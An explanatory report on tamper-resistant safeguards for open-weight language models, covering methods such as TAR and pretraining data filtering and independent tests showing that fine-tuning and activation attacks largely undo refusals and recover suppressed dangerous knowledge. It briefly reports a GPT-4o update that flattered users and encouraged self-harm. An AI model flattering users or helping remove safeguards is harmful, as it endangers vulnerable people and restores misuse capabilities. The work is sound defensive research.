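# Tamper-resistant safeguards and the wider release of open-weight AI models

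## What is an open-weight release, and what does it mean for a safeguard to resist tampering?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The parameters, usually called weights, are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, and someone who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for it. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a host controls, and users can reach it only through the service they provide. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, all from Chinese companies, are among the best-known open-weight models of 2026. Most of OpenAI's models are closed, but it has published a pair of open-weight models called gpt-oss.

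"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases developers call open leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model. Licenses also matter less than one might expect. Meta's license prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

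Publishing a model's weights lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt the model to their own work, and it allows some safety research that is impossible without access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones on tests of hacking ability. This small gap makes the safety problem pressing. Researchers have responded with tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections inside the weights that are meant to survive a stated amount of interference by users. If developers and governments believe that these safeguards work, they may allow the publication of models they would otherwise have kept closed, so research meant to reduce a dangerous capability could spread capability more widely.

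### What a developer gives up at release

A closed model runs on its host's servers, so the host can inspect every request and answer. It can run a classifier, a separate program that flags and blocks dangerous requests or answers, and it can watch accounts for signs of abuse and close them. These measures are not part of the model and work because the host controls access to it.

A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer can't see how it is used and has no account to close. The developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable to release but trivial to disable. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they are still modestly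 useful because they reduce accidental harm and stop some unsophisticated users.

A developer also cannot take back a release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, and everyone who used the service got it. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model, but existing copies would have kept working as before. Removing the download page slows a model's spread but doesn't reverse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer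 Z.AI, therefore describes release as one-directional, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

### Safeguards inside the weights

The remaining safeguards are those the developer can build into the weights themselves. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge it declines to share. Knowledge removal, usually called unlearning, trains a finished model until it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Pretraining data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the text from which the model first learns. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates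 attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that those attempts achieve little. This last method requires an existing safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) start with a large language model (LLM, a model that produces text) that has already undergone refusal training or knowledge removal, then train it to keep that safeguard.

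Tampering means any change a user makes to a downloaded model to get past its safeguards. The usual form is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes interference with a model's internal activity while it runs. The definition also covers accidents, because a company that fine-tunes a model for a harmless product can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

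Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical hope is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. The cost of training a new model also limits how much protection a safeguard can offer. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude from their analysis attackers willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train a model with no safeguards.

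### What a claim of tamper-resistance has to state

Tamper-resistance is a matter of degree, so a regulator learns very little from being told only that a safeguard is "tamper-resistant". A usable claim specifies which modifications it covers, the attacker's assumed budget, which dangerous capability it concerns and how the testers measured it, and what level of that capability the model has after the attack.

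Versions of these parts appear in the technical definitions. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define resistance to fine-tuning as a waiting time. Let θ be the released weights and θₜ the weights after t steps of an attack A. Let L be the model's error on the dangerous task and ε an error low enough for the attacker to count as success. The waiting time is then

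τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected value of L(θₜ) is at most ε.

A guarantee is a number B that is no larger than τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a stated family. The quickest attack in the family therefore limits how large B can be, and an attack outside the family may be quicker still. A developer who tests only slow attacks will get a large number that is little evidence of resistance to a competent adversary. This definition fixes a level of harmful performance and reports the budget needed to reach it. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) instead fixes the attacker's budget and requires the model to stay under a ceiling on harmful performance at every step; "strong" resistance would mean staying under that ceiling however long the training went on. Under either definition, a result means little unless it is reported with both the budget and the level of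 harmful performance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer publishes a model called Heron and makes a claim for it about virology.

| Part of the claim | What the developer claims for Heron | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | Fine-tuning of any or all of the weights | Other ways of altering the model; handing it dangerous documents to read |
| Attacker's budget | 5,000 steps on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of virology text, at a computing cost of $2,000 | An attacker with $20,000 |
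| Capability and measure | Expert knowledge of virology, as the share of four-choice questions the model answers correctly | Practical laboratory help; chemistry; hacking |
| Level remaining | At most 32% correct after the attack, where guessing gives 25% and the same model without the safeguard scores 70% | Whether a model that scores 32% is still of some use to an attacker |

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a claim in the same form. It reports that models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, as measured by WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions. The paper's summary gives the exact budget but describes the outcome only as "substantial resistance", so readers have to look at the scores for the fourth part.

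The attacker's budget is probably the easiest part of a tamper-resistance claim to misread, because researchers count it in steps, tokens, computing or effort, and a large number in one unit can be a small one in another. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The relevant measure for misuse is the circumvention cost, meaning everything it takes to bring the dangerous capability back to a useful level. That includes finding suitable training data, and it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. The budget "is controlled entirely by the attacker", as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) puts it, so a test that stops at 500 steps gives no assurance about an attack that runs even one step longer.

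A safeguard that almost no one could remove can still fail if one capable group removes it and shares the modified model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and observe that these groups interact. A professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model.

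Tamper resistance is hard to measure. WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its designers deliberately avoided hazardous questions and asked about related expert knowledge, reasoning that a model without that knowledge would also lack the hazardous knowledge. This is sensible for public research, but a score on such questions is still an indirect sign of whether a model could help someone do harm. Researchers also need to measure general ability. As Tamirisa and colleagues note, a developer could make a model perfectly safe by overwriting its weights with noise, but that model would be useless. An attacker likewise gains little from a model that answers every dangerous question badly. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model largely keeps its general abilities, and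 in their main comparison they allow a loss of at most 10% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Few published claims can be compared easily in these terms. Hossain and colleagues found that papers proposing defenses differ in the attacks they test, the attackers they assume and the measures they report, which makes it hard to tell which defense is stronger. Qi et al. (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, urge researchers to confine their claims to narrow, well-defined threats that they have examined rigorously. Someone deciding on a release can then see which threats a claim covers.

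### From a safeguard to wider access

A safeguard can widen access to AI capabilities. Researchers build the safeguard, and they or the developer that adopts it claim that it resists tampering. A company or regulator relies on that claim to permit a release that it would otherwise have refused or postponed. The developer then publishes a more capable model than it otherwise would have, and more people can use capabilities of that kind. This last step is capability diffusion, and a release that would not have happened without belief in the safeguard is an induced release.

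Papers often explicitly tie the wider release of open-weight models to better safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that progress on tamper-resistance would give regulators and developers a valuable tool, because it would ease the dilemma of models that serve both good and harmful ends. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open their models only on credible evidence that the risks are under control, and expect this to let developers share more capable models. The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into green (full publication), yellow (restricted or staged access) and red (suspended release) zones. Its estimate of the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safeguards will last, so convincing evidence of durability could move a model from yellow to green. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for both American research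 into removing dangerous capabilities and tens of billions of dollars of federal money for companies that produce leading open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety.

None of this shows that a safeguard led to any particular release. Companies publish weights to win customers and attract outside developers, among other reasons, and many would have published with or without a safeguard. In those cases, even a moderately effective safeguard is almost entirely beneficial, because it makes misuse harder and the weights would have been released anyway. The worry applies only where the safeguard changed the company's decision about whether to publish.

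When a claim of tamper resistance leads to the release of a stronger model than the public would otherwise have had, the consequences depend on whether the claim is true. If it is, the dangerous capability it names stays hard to recover, and only the model's uncovered capabilities spread. These are the abilities the safeguard never tried to remove, such as general programming or skill at AI research, and they may be harmless or beneficial, or may carry risks of their own. If the claim is false, the dangerous capability spreads too. The developer cannot withdraw a published model, so for one that moves into the red zone after publication, Tse and colleagues can offer only measures by the rest of society.

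The permission also depends on what people believe about the safeguard at the time. Qi et al. warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that flawed testing can create a false sense of security that affects policymaking and deployment decisions. A sound claim can do similar damage if its conditions are left out when it is repeated. Heron's developer might be right that the safeguard withstands 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. But if a regulator hears that Heron cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and permits its release on that understanding, an attacker may recover the capability with 20,000 steps, which the developer's claim did not cover.

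## How do the main methods work, and what do their authors report?

The two best-known ways of making an open-weight model resist tampering are Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and pretraining data filtering. TAR, developed by Tamirisa and colleagues, takes a finished model and trains it against simulated attacks. Filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance*, removes dangerous material from the data before the model is trained on it. According to the researchers' own figures, filtering withstands much more fine-tuning and reduces general ability less, but a developer cannot add it to a model that already exists.

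### Training against simulated attacks

For dangerous knowledge, TAR's starting safeguard is a form of knowledge removal that pushes the model's internal activity toward random values whenever it reads text on the dangerous subject. The tamper-resistance training that follows runs one loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the current weights on dangerous material for 64 steps. The outer loop then checks how the attacked copy performs on the dangerous subject, and adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack achieves less next time. The experiments on dangerous knowledge used 750 rounds of this. The aim is to find weights θ that minimize

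λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the kinds of attack in the training set. L_TR is a penalty that falls as the attacked model gets worse at the dangerous subject. L_retain penalizes lost general ability. It adds the model's prediction error on harmless text to a measure of how far its internal activity on that text has drifted since tamper-resistance training began. The two λs set how much each penalty counts, and in the biology and hacking experiments λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1.

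Minimizing the L_TR term exactly would require calculating how every small change to θ alters the whole course of an attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It finds the change that would make the shifted model perform worse and applies that change to the original weights. It also reuses intermediate points of each 64-step attack as separate, shorter attacks, so one simulation provides many examples.

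The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making large errors on dangerous text after an attack, it learned to make the attacker's error rise sharply in the first few steps. The error soon fell again, so this gave little protection against an attacker who kept training. Rewarding uncertainty worked better, and the attacker's error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. A maximally uncertain model gives every possible next word the same probability, so its output on the subject carries no information.

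Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and made separate versions for biology, chemistry and hacking. They attacked each version with 24 or 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually 500 steps long, and averaged each result over three runs. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions that the models answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%. RMU is a widely used knowledge removal method without tamper-resistant training. The last column shows general knowledge, measured on MMLU, a broad test, with the related subjects left out.

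| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | TAR after the most successful attack | RMU after attack, average | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The averages are much better than RMU's, which are close to those of a model with no safeguard. For biology, though, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model's score at 30% or below, while the other eight raised it to 43% or more. One of those eight raised it to 68%, almost its original level. An attacker can try several methods and keep whichever works, so 68% is more informative than the average for anyone deciding on a release. The chemistry and hacking versions resisted the attacks more evenly.

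The paper links TAR's uneven results to differences between the test attacks and the simulated ones. Adding a kind of attack to the simulations helps against that kind. An attack that had defeated an earlier biology version left that version at 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues included a short form of the attack in training, the figure fell to 29.7%. This result is more reassuring for a developer who knows which attacks to expect than for one about to publish weights that people can go on attacking for years.

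In repeated runs, the protection held for 500 steps regardless of the order of the attack data. At 1,000 steps, the result depended on that order. Outside researchers found this weakness first, and Tamirisa and colleagues then confirmed it.

General knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a company whose model competes on them. Legitimate users could still improve the model. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its score on dangerous biology by only two points. But when TAR resists an attack, the attacked model becomes poor at everything else too. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, but concede that it could also affect an honest user whose data happens to include some of the restricted subject.

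TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the version trained to keep refusing complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with standard refusal training. Its score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection, but TAR runs a new simulation for every outer step, so the computation required grows quickly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that reuses each simulated attack. It simulates a 300-step attack, records the total shift in the weights, and trains the model to behave safely under that shift for 1,000 steps before simulating another attack. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 2.25 hours with PATCHER, compared with 2.5 hours for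 TAR and one hour for ordinary safety training.

PATCHER is designed to protect refusals, not to remove knowledge. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics, the protected model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. Those harmful examples came from the same collection that PATCHER had used to simulate attacks during training. When they came from two other collections, the protected model complied with 37% of requests, compared with 70% for the ordinary model, in one case and 71%, compared with 76%, in the other. Like TAR, PATCHER works best against attacks that resemble its training. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

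### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter for training data. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology that could be misused. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on expert-labeled examples to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the models.

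They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, so that the models differed mainly in filtering. The stricter version didn't use the classifier and removed every document the term list caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of documents there.

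O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio, the standard test, gets 46% right without any knowledge of biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer without being shown the others. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. Filtering did not lower scores on tests unrelated to biology.

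To test resistance to tampering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, which took some 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. They also did better in every tampering test except an attack on the model's internal activity, scored with multiple-choice questions. The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology unchanged but soon removed the protection that circuit breaking provides. Companies that adapt a filtered model would therefore not remove its safeguard by accident.

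Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but less so for a strong model that could combine many documents into a workable plan. The models in this study were too weak to show how much that would help.

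Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They hypothesize that filtering works better on scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small share of documents, than on a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, which requires no particular knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge is a further difficulty because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that overlap this much with useful ones.

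O'Brien and colleagues call the fine-tuning that their models withstood "not a very large amount". They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data, especially on subjects more hazardous than the fairly harmless ones in the tests. They stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so the experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a modest model. Their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, because an untried attack might work better.

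### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Knowledge removal is applied to a model that has already learned the dangerous facts, and much of what it learned probably remains in its weights, disconnected from its answers. A little fine-tuning can restore the connection, and may also bring back facts that were not in the attacker's examples. If a model was never trained on the material, there is no such knowledge to recover, so the attacker needs enough material to teach it the subject.

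In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with small models. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly the same outputs in both languages, so that it appeared to have forgotten Korean. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster.

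They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three had behaved alike before the fine-tuning, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something that remained in its weights. They found the same pattern when the knowledge to be forgotten was multiplication and division. Questioning a model therefore cannot establish whether the knowledge has gone, so people assessing a safeguard have to try to restore that knowledge.

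The experiment also suggests a remedy: distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary knowledge removal to a model, then distilled it into a new one with random starting weights. The new model learned the useful abilities without most of the hidden knowledge. In some tests, it was nearly as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

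Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They set the new starting weights to

(1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where θ_suppressed is the model after knowledge removal, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and as α approaches 1 almost nothing of the old model survives. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage gave more protection and took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. It also required labels on only 0.01% of the training data, where filtering requires someone or something to check all of it.

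Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and hacking knowledge, but the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly 5 points, and some rival methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair phase, which used a tiny fraction of the data used to train the original model. A large developer could run a longer one, but these results don't show how much that would help.

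### Finer filters and removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous material, and filters make mistakes. The biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of its target documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). A dangerous paragraph can also sit inside an otherwise harmless document. The newer methods mostly try to remove knowledge more precisely or to limit the effect of labeling errors.

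Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. During training, their models either receive the flagged tokens but are not trained to predict them, or receive a placeholder instead. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. With token filtering, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent was an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models were also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models treated with a leading knowledge removal method.

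The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because critics could reasonably dismiss results from small models. But larger models also learn more from each example, so they may learn more from a few documents that the filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider it unsettled whether larger models will need more extensive filtering, and whether they could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text.

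Filtering can be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically interrupted the training to push them away from predicting medical text correctly. A one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. So suppression can be hard to undo, and it seems to be harder to undo when it happens during a model's initial training.

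Shilov and colleagues instead try to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights, which they reserve before training starts. Text labeled as dangerous can change only those weights, while text known to be harmless trains the rest of the model to work without them. Unlabeled text can change any of the weights. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method of Shilov and colleagues handles unlabeled dangerous text better than filtering does. A filter lets this text through, and the model learns from it as usual. In their method, the reserved weights have already specialized in the subject, so they absorb most of the unlabeled text too. In a test with a small bilingual model, where Spanish stood in for dangerous knowledge, up to 40% of the Spanish text went unlabeled. The rest of the model learned no more from it than an ordinary model would have learned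 from 2% of that text.

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a strictly filtered model and seven times as many as for RMU. Those steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, almost a third of what O'Brien and colleagues used in 10,000 steps, so comparing the two studies' step counts reveals very little about which safeguard is stronger. The method made training about 5–6% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept, and expect the finished model, like a filtered one, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

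*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects. The researchers attach separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language, and a developer can remove any combination of them after a single training run. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the gap between the reduced model and a complete one widened as the models got larger.

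When half the data lacked labels, the modules did better than filtering, but neither did very well. On the removed subjects, the modular model still performed like a complete model that had received 60% of its training, and the filtered model like one that had received 85%. The tampering test was also light, with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning per subject. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect one with more resources to recover part of the knowledge, as it could from a filtered model. They add that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that overlaps with it.

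### What the researchers want the methods for

Wider release was a motive from the beginning. The abstract of the TAR paper gives the weakness of existing safeguards as a reason to find new ways of "enabling the safe release of open-weight LLMs". In an October 2024 talk, Mantas Mazeika, who led the project with Tamirisa and colleagues, described a choice between two evils. He said open-weight models spread the benefits of AI, reduce the concentration of power and help safety researchers, but publishing one gives it to everyone, including terrorist groups. The TAR paper also mentions a legal motive, since a company that publishes a model criminals can easily adapt may be failing in its duty to take reasonable care.

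Tamirisa and colleagues write that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance and that it should supplement other measures. O'Brien and colleagues present their work as support for methods and standards for managing the risks of open-weight models. They call filtering a promising layer of defense and say that monitoring and other measures outside the model may also be necessary. PATCHER's developers hope that it will contribute to the responsible deployment of open-weight models.

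Roland and colleagues come closest to describing wider access as a result of the safeguard. They mainly want to let a company offer sensitive abilities only to approved customers, but they write that the method could reduce misuse while enabling developers "to deploy capable models more broadly". They suggest that removing the sensitive modules before publishing the weights would permit "model releases with purely beneficial capabilities". That claim goes further than their experiments can support, given the size of the models and how little fine-tuning they had to withstand.

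Removable weights could also affect whether a company publishes a model, by making publication cheaper. A company that wants to sell a complete model and publish a filtered one now has to train both. With the methods of Shilov and colleagues or Roland and colleagues, it could produce both versions in a single training run and publish the reduced one at little extra cost.

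## Do the claims survive independent testing?

Most of the results described so far come from the people who built the safeguards. When other researchers repeated or expanded the tests, safeguards added to a finished model usually did much worse than their developers had reported. Pretraining data filtering has a better record, but independent researchers have barely tested it on language models.

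### How the claim for TAR shrank

Tamirisa and colleagues posted the first version of the TAR paper in August 2024. In the abstract, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" and called tamper-resistance "a tractable problem". The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2025. By then they had changed "thousands" to "hundreds" and claimed only that progress "is possible". They had also revised the assumptions and results behind these claims.

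| | Preprint, August 2024 | Conference version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the safeguard lasts, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Attacker's assumed budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | about 500 steps |
| Test attacks on the biology model | 28, usually of 1,000 steps | 26, usually of 500 steps |
| Average biology score after an attack (guessing gives 25%) | 31.3% | 35.2% |
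| Cost in general knowledge | "a modest trade-off" | 10.6 points on average |

The attacks in the conference version were shorter but recovered more knowledge on average. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the developers had replaced the biology model in the meantime. On October 14, 2024, they reported a data contamination problem in one of the datasets meant to preserve the model's general abilities, in the project's public code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). They trained a new model and asked other researchers to test it instead of the one behind the August results.

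Tamirisa and colleagues already reported in the preprint that two of the 28 attacks, both using a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute, defeated the safeguard. They expected later work to fix this easily, and they still call the problem tractable in the main text of the conference version. The preprint's abstract didn't mention the failures, so a policymaker who read only the abstract would have come away with a much stronger claim than the paper supported.

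Tamirisa and colleagues thank five of the researchers who wrote *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in the acknowledgments of the conference version, so that group's criticism probably influenced the revision.

### What small changes to a test can do

The critics, Qi et al. of Princeton University and Google, examined TAR and an earlier safeguard called RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal response to harmful questions into random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi et al. tested the models that the two teams had published, mostly with the kinds of attack that each team claimed its safeguard could resist.

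Qi et al. first reran the original attacks. Fine-tuning results vary by chance, for example with the order of the training examples, so they ran three of TAR's test attacks five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. Those results were reproducible, since the reported figures fell within the range that Qi et al. found. But the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60%, compared with about 70% for the model with no safeguard. RepNoise's developers had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi et al. shuffled them, the most harmful of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one at two of the three settings they tried.

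Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi et al. ran them with a widely used training program instead of each team's own. A minor adjustment to the training settings, which TAR's developers had not tested, made an unreliable attack succeed every time.

One weakness appeared without any tampering. The first TAR model got about 25% on the biology questions, the same as guessing, when it was scored on the answer letter it gave the highest probability. When Qi et al. asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or another AI model grade the full replies, the score rose above 45%. The replacement model didn't have this problem, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

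Most seriously, Qi et al. conclude that these safeguards mostly hide information rather than remove it. Fine-tuning RepNoise's model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR's model on the harmless biology text that its developers had wanted it to remember largely restored its score on dangerous biology. If the knowledge had been removed, text that didn't contain it should not have brought it back. The conclusion also fits the small-scale experiments in which Lee and colleagues retaught Korean to a model that seemed to have forgotten it.

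These findings cover two methods from 2024, and Qi et al. acknowledge that later versions might do better. By 2026 there were many newer defenses to test.

### Tests in 2026

The broadest test so far is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Earlier studies had often tried each attack with a few fixed settings. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result among those in which the model lost no more than 10% of its ability. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

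For every one of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added safeguard, and only TAR clearly lowered the worst result, by 0.12. But TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the original, and few companies would publish a model that had lost so much. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

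Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves. TAR reduced the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability, yet the models' harmfulness after attacks was still 0.70 or higher. In a smaller trial, unprotected models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

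TamperBench measures how well refusals survive tampering, so its results provide little evidence about knowledge removal, for which TAR's developers made their strongest claims, and none about filtered models. TAR's developers reported only a small gain for refusals, and TamperBench's results are largely consistent with that. In a TamperBench abstract on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization, Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as a leading defense. In the conference version, they drop that finding and conclude that current defenses largely fail.

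People can also tamper with a model without training it. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known attacks of this kind in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM is designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone trains it for harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered under the more effective attack.

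| Safeguard | Harmful requests answered, no attack | Harmful requests answered, after attack | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 47.4% |

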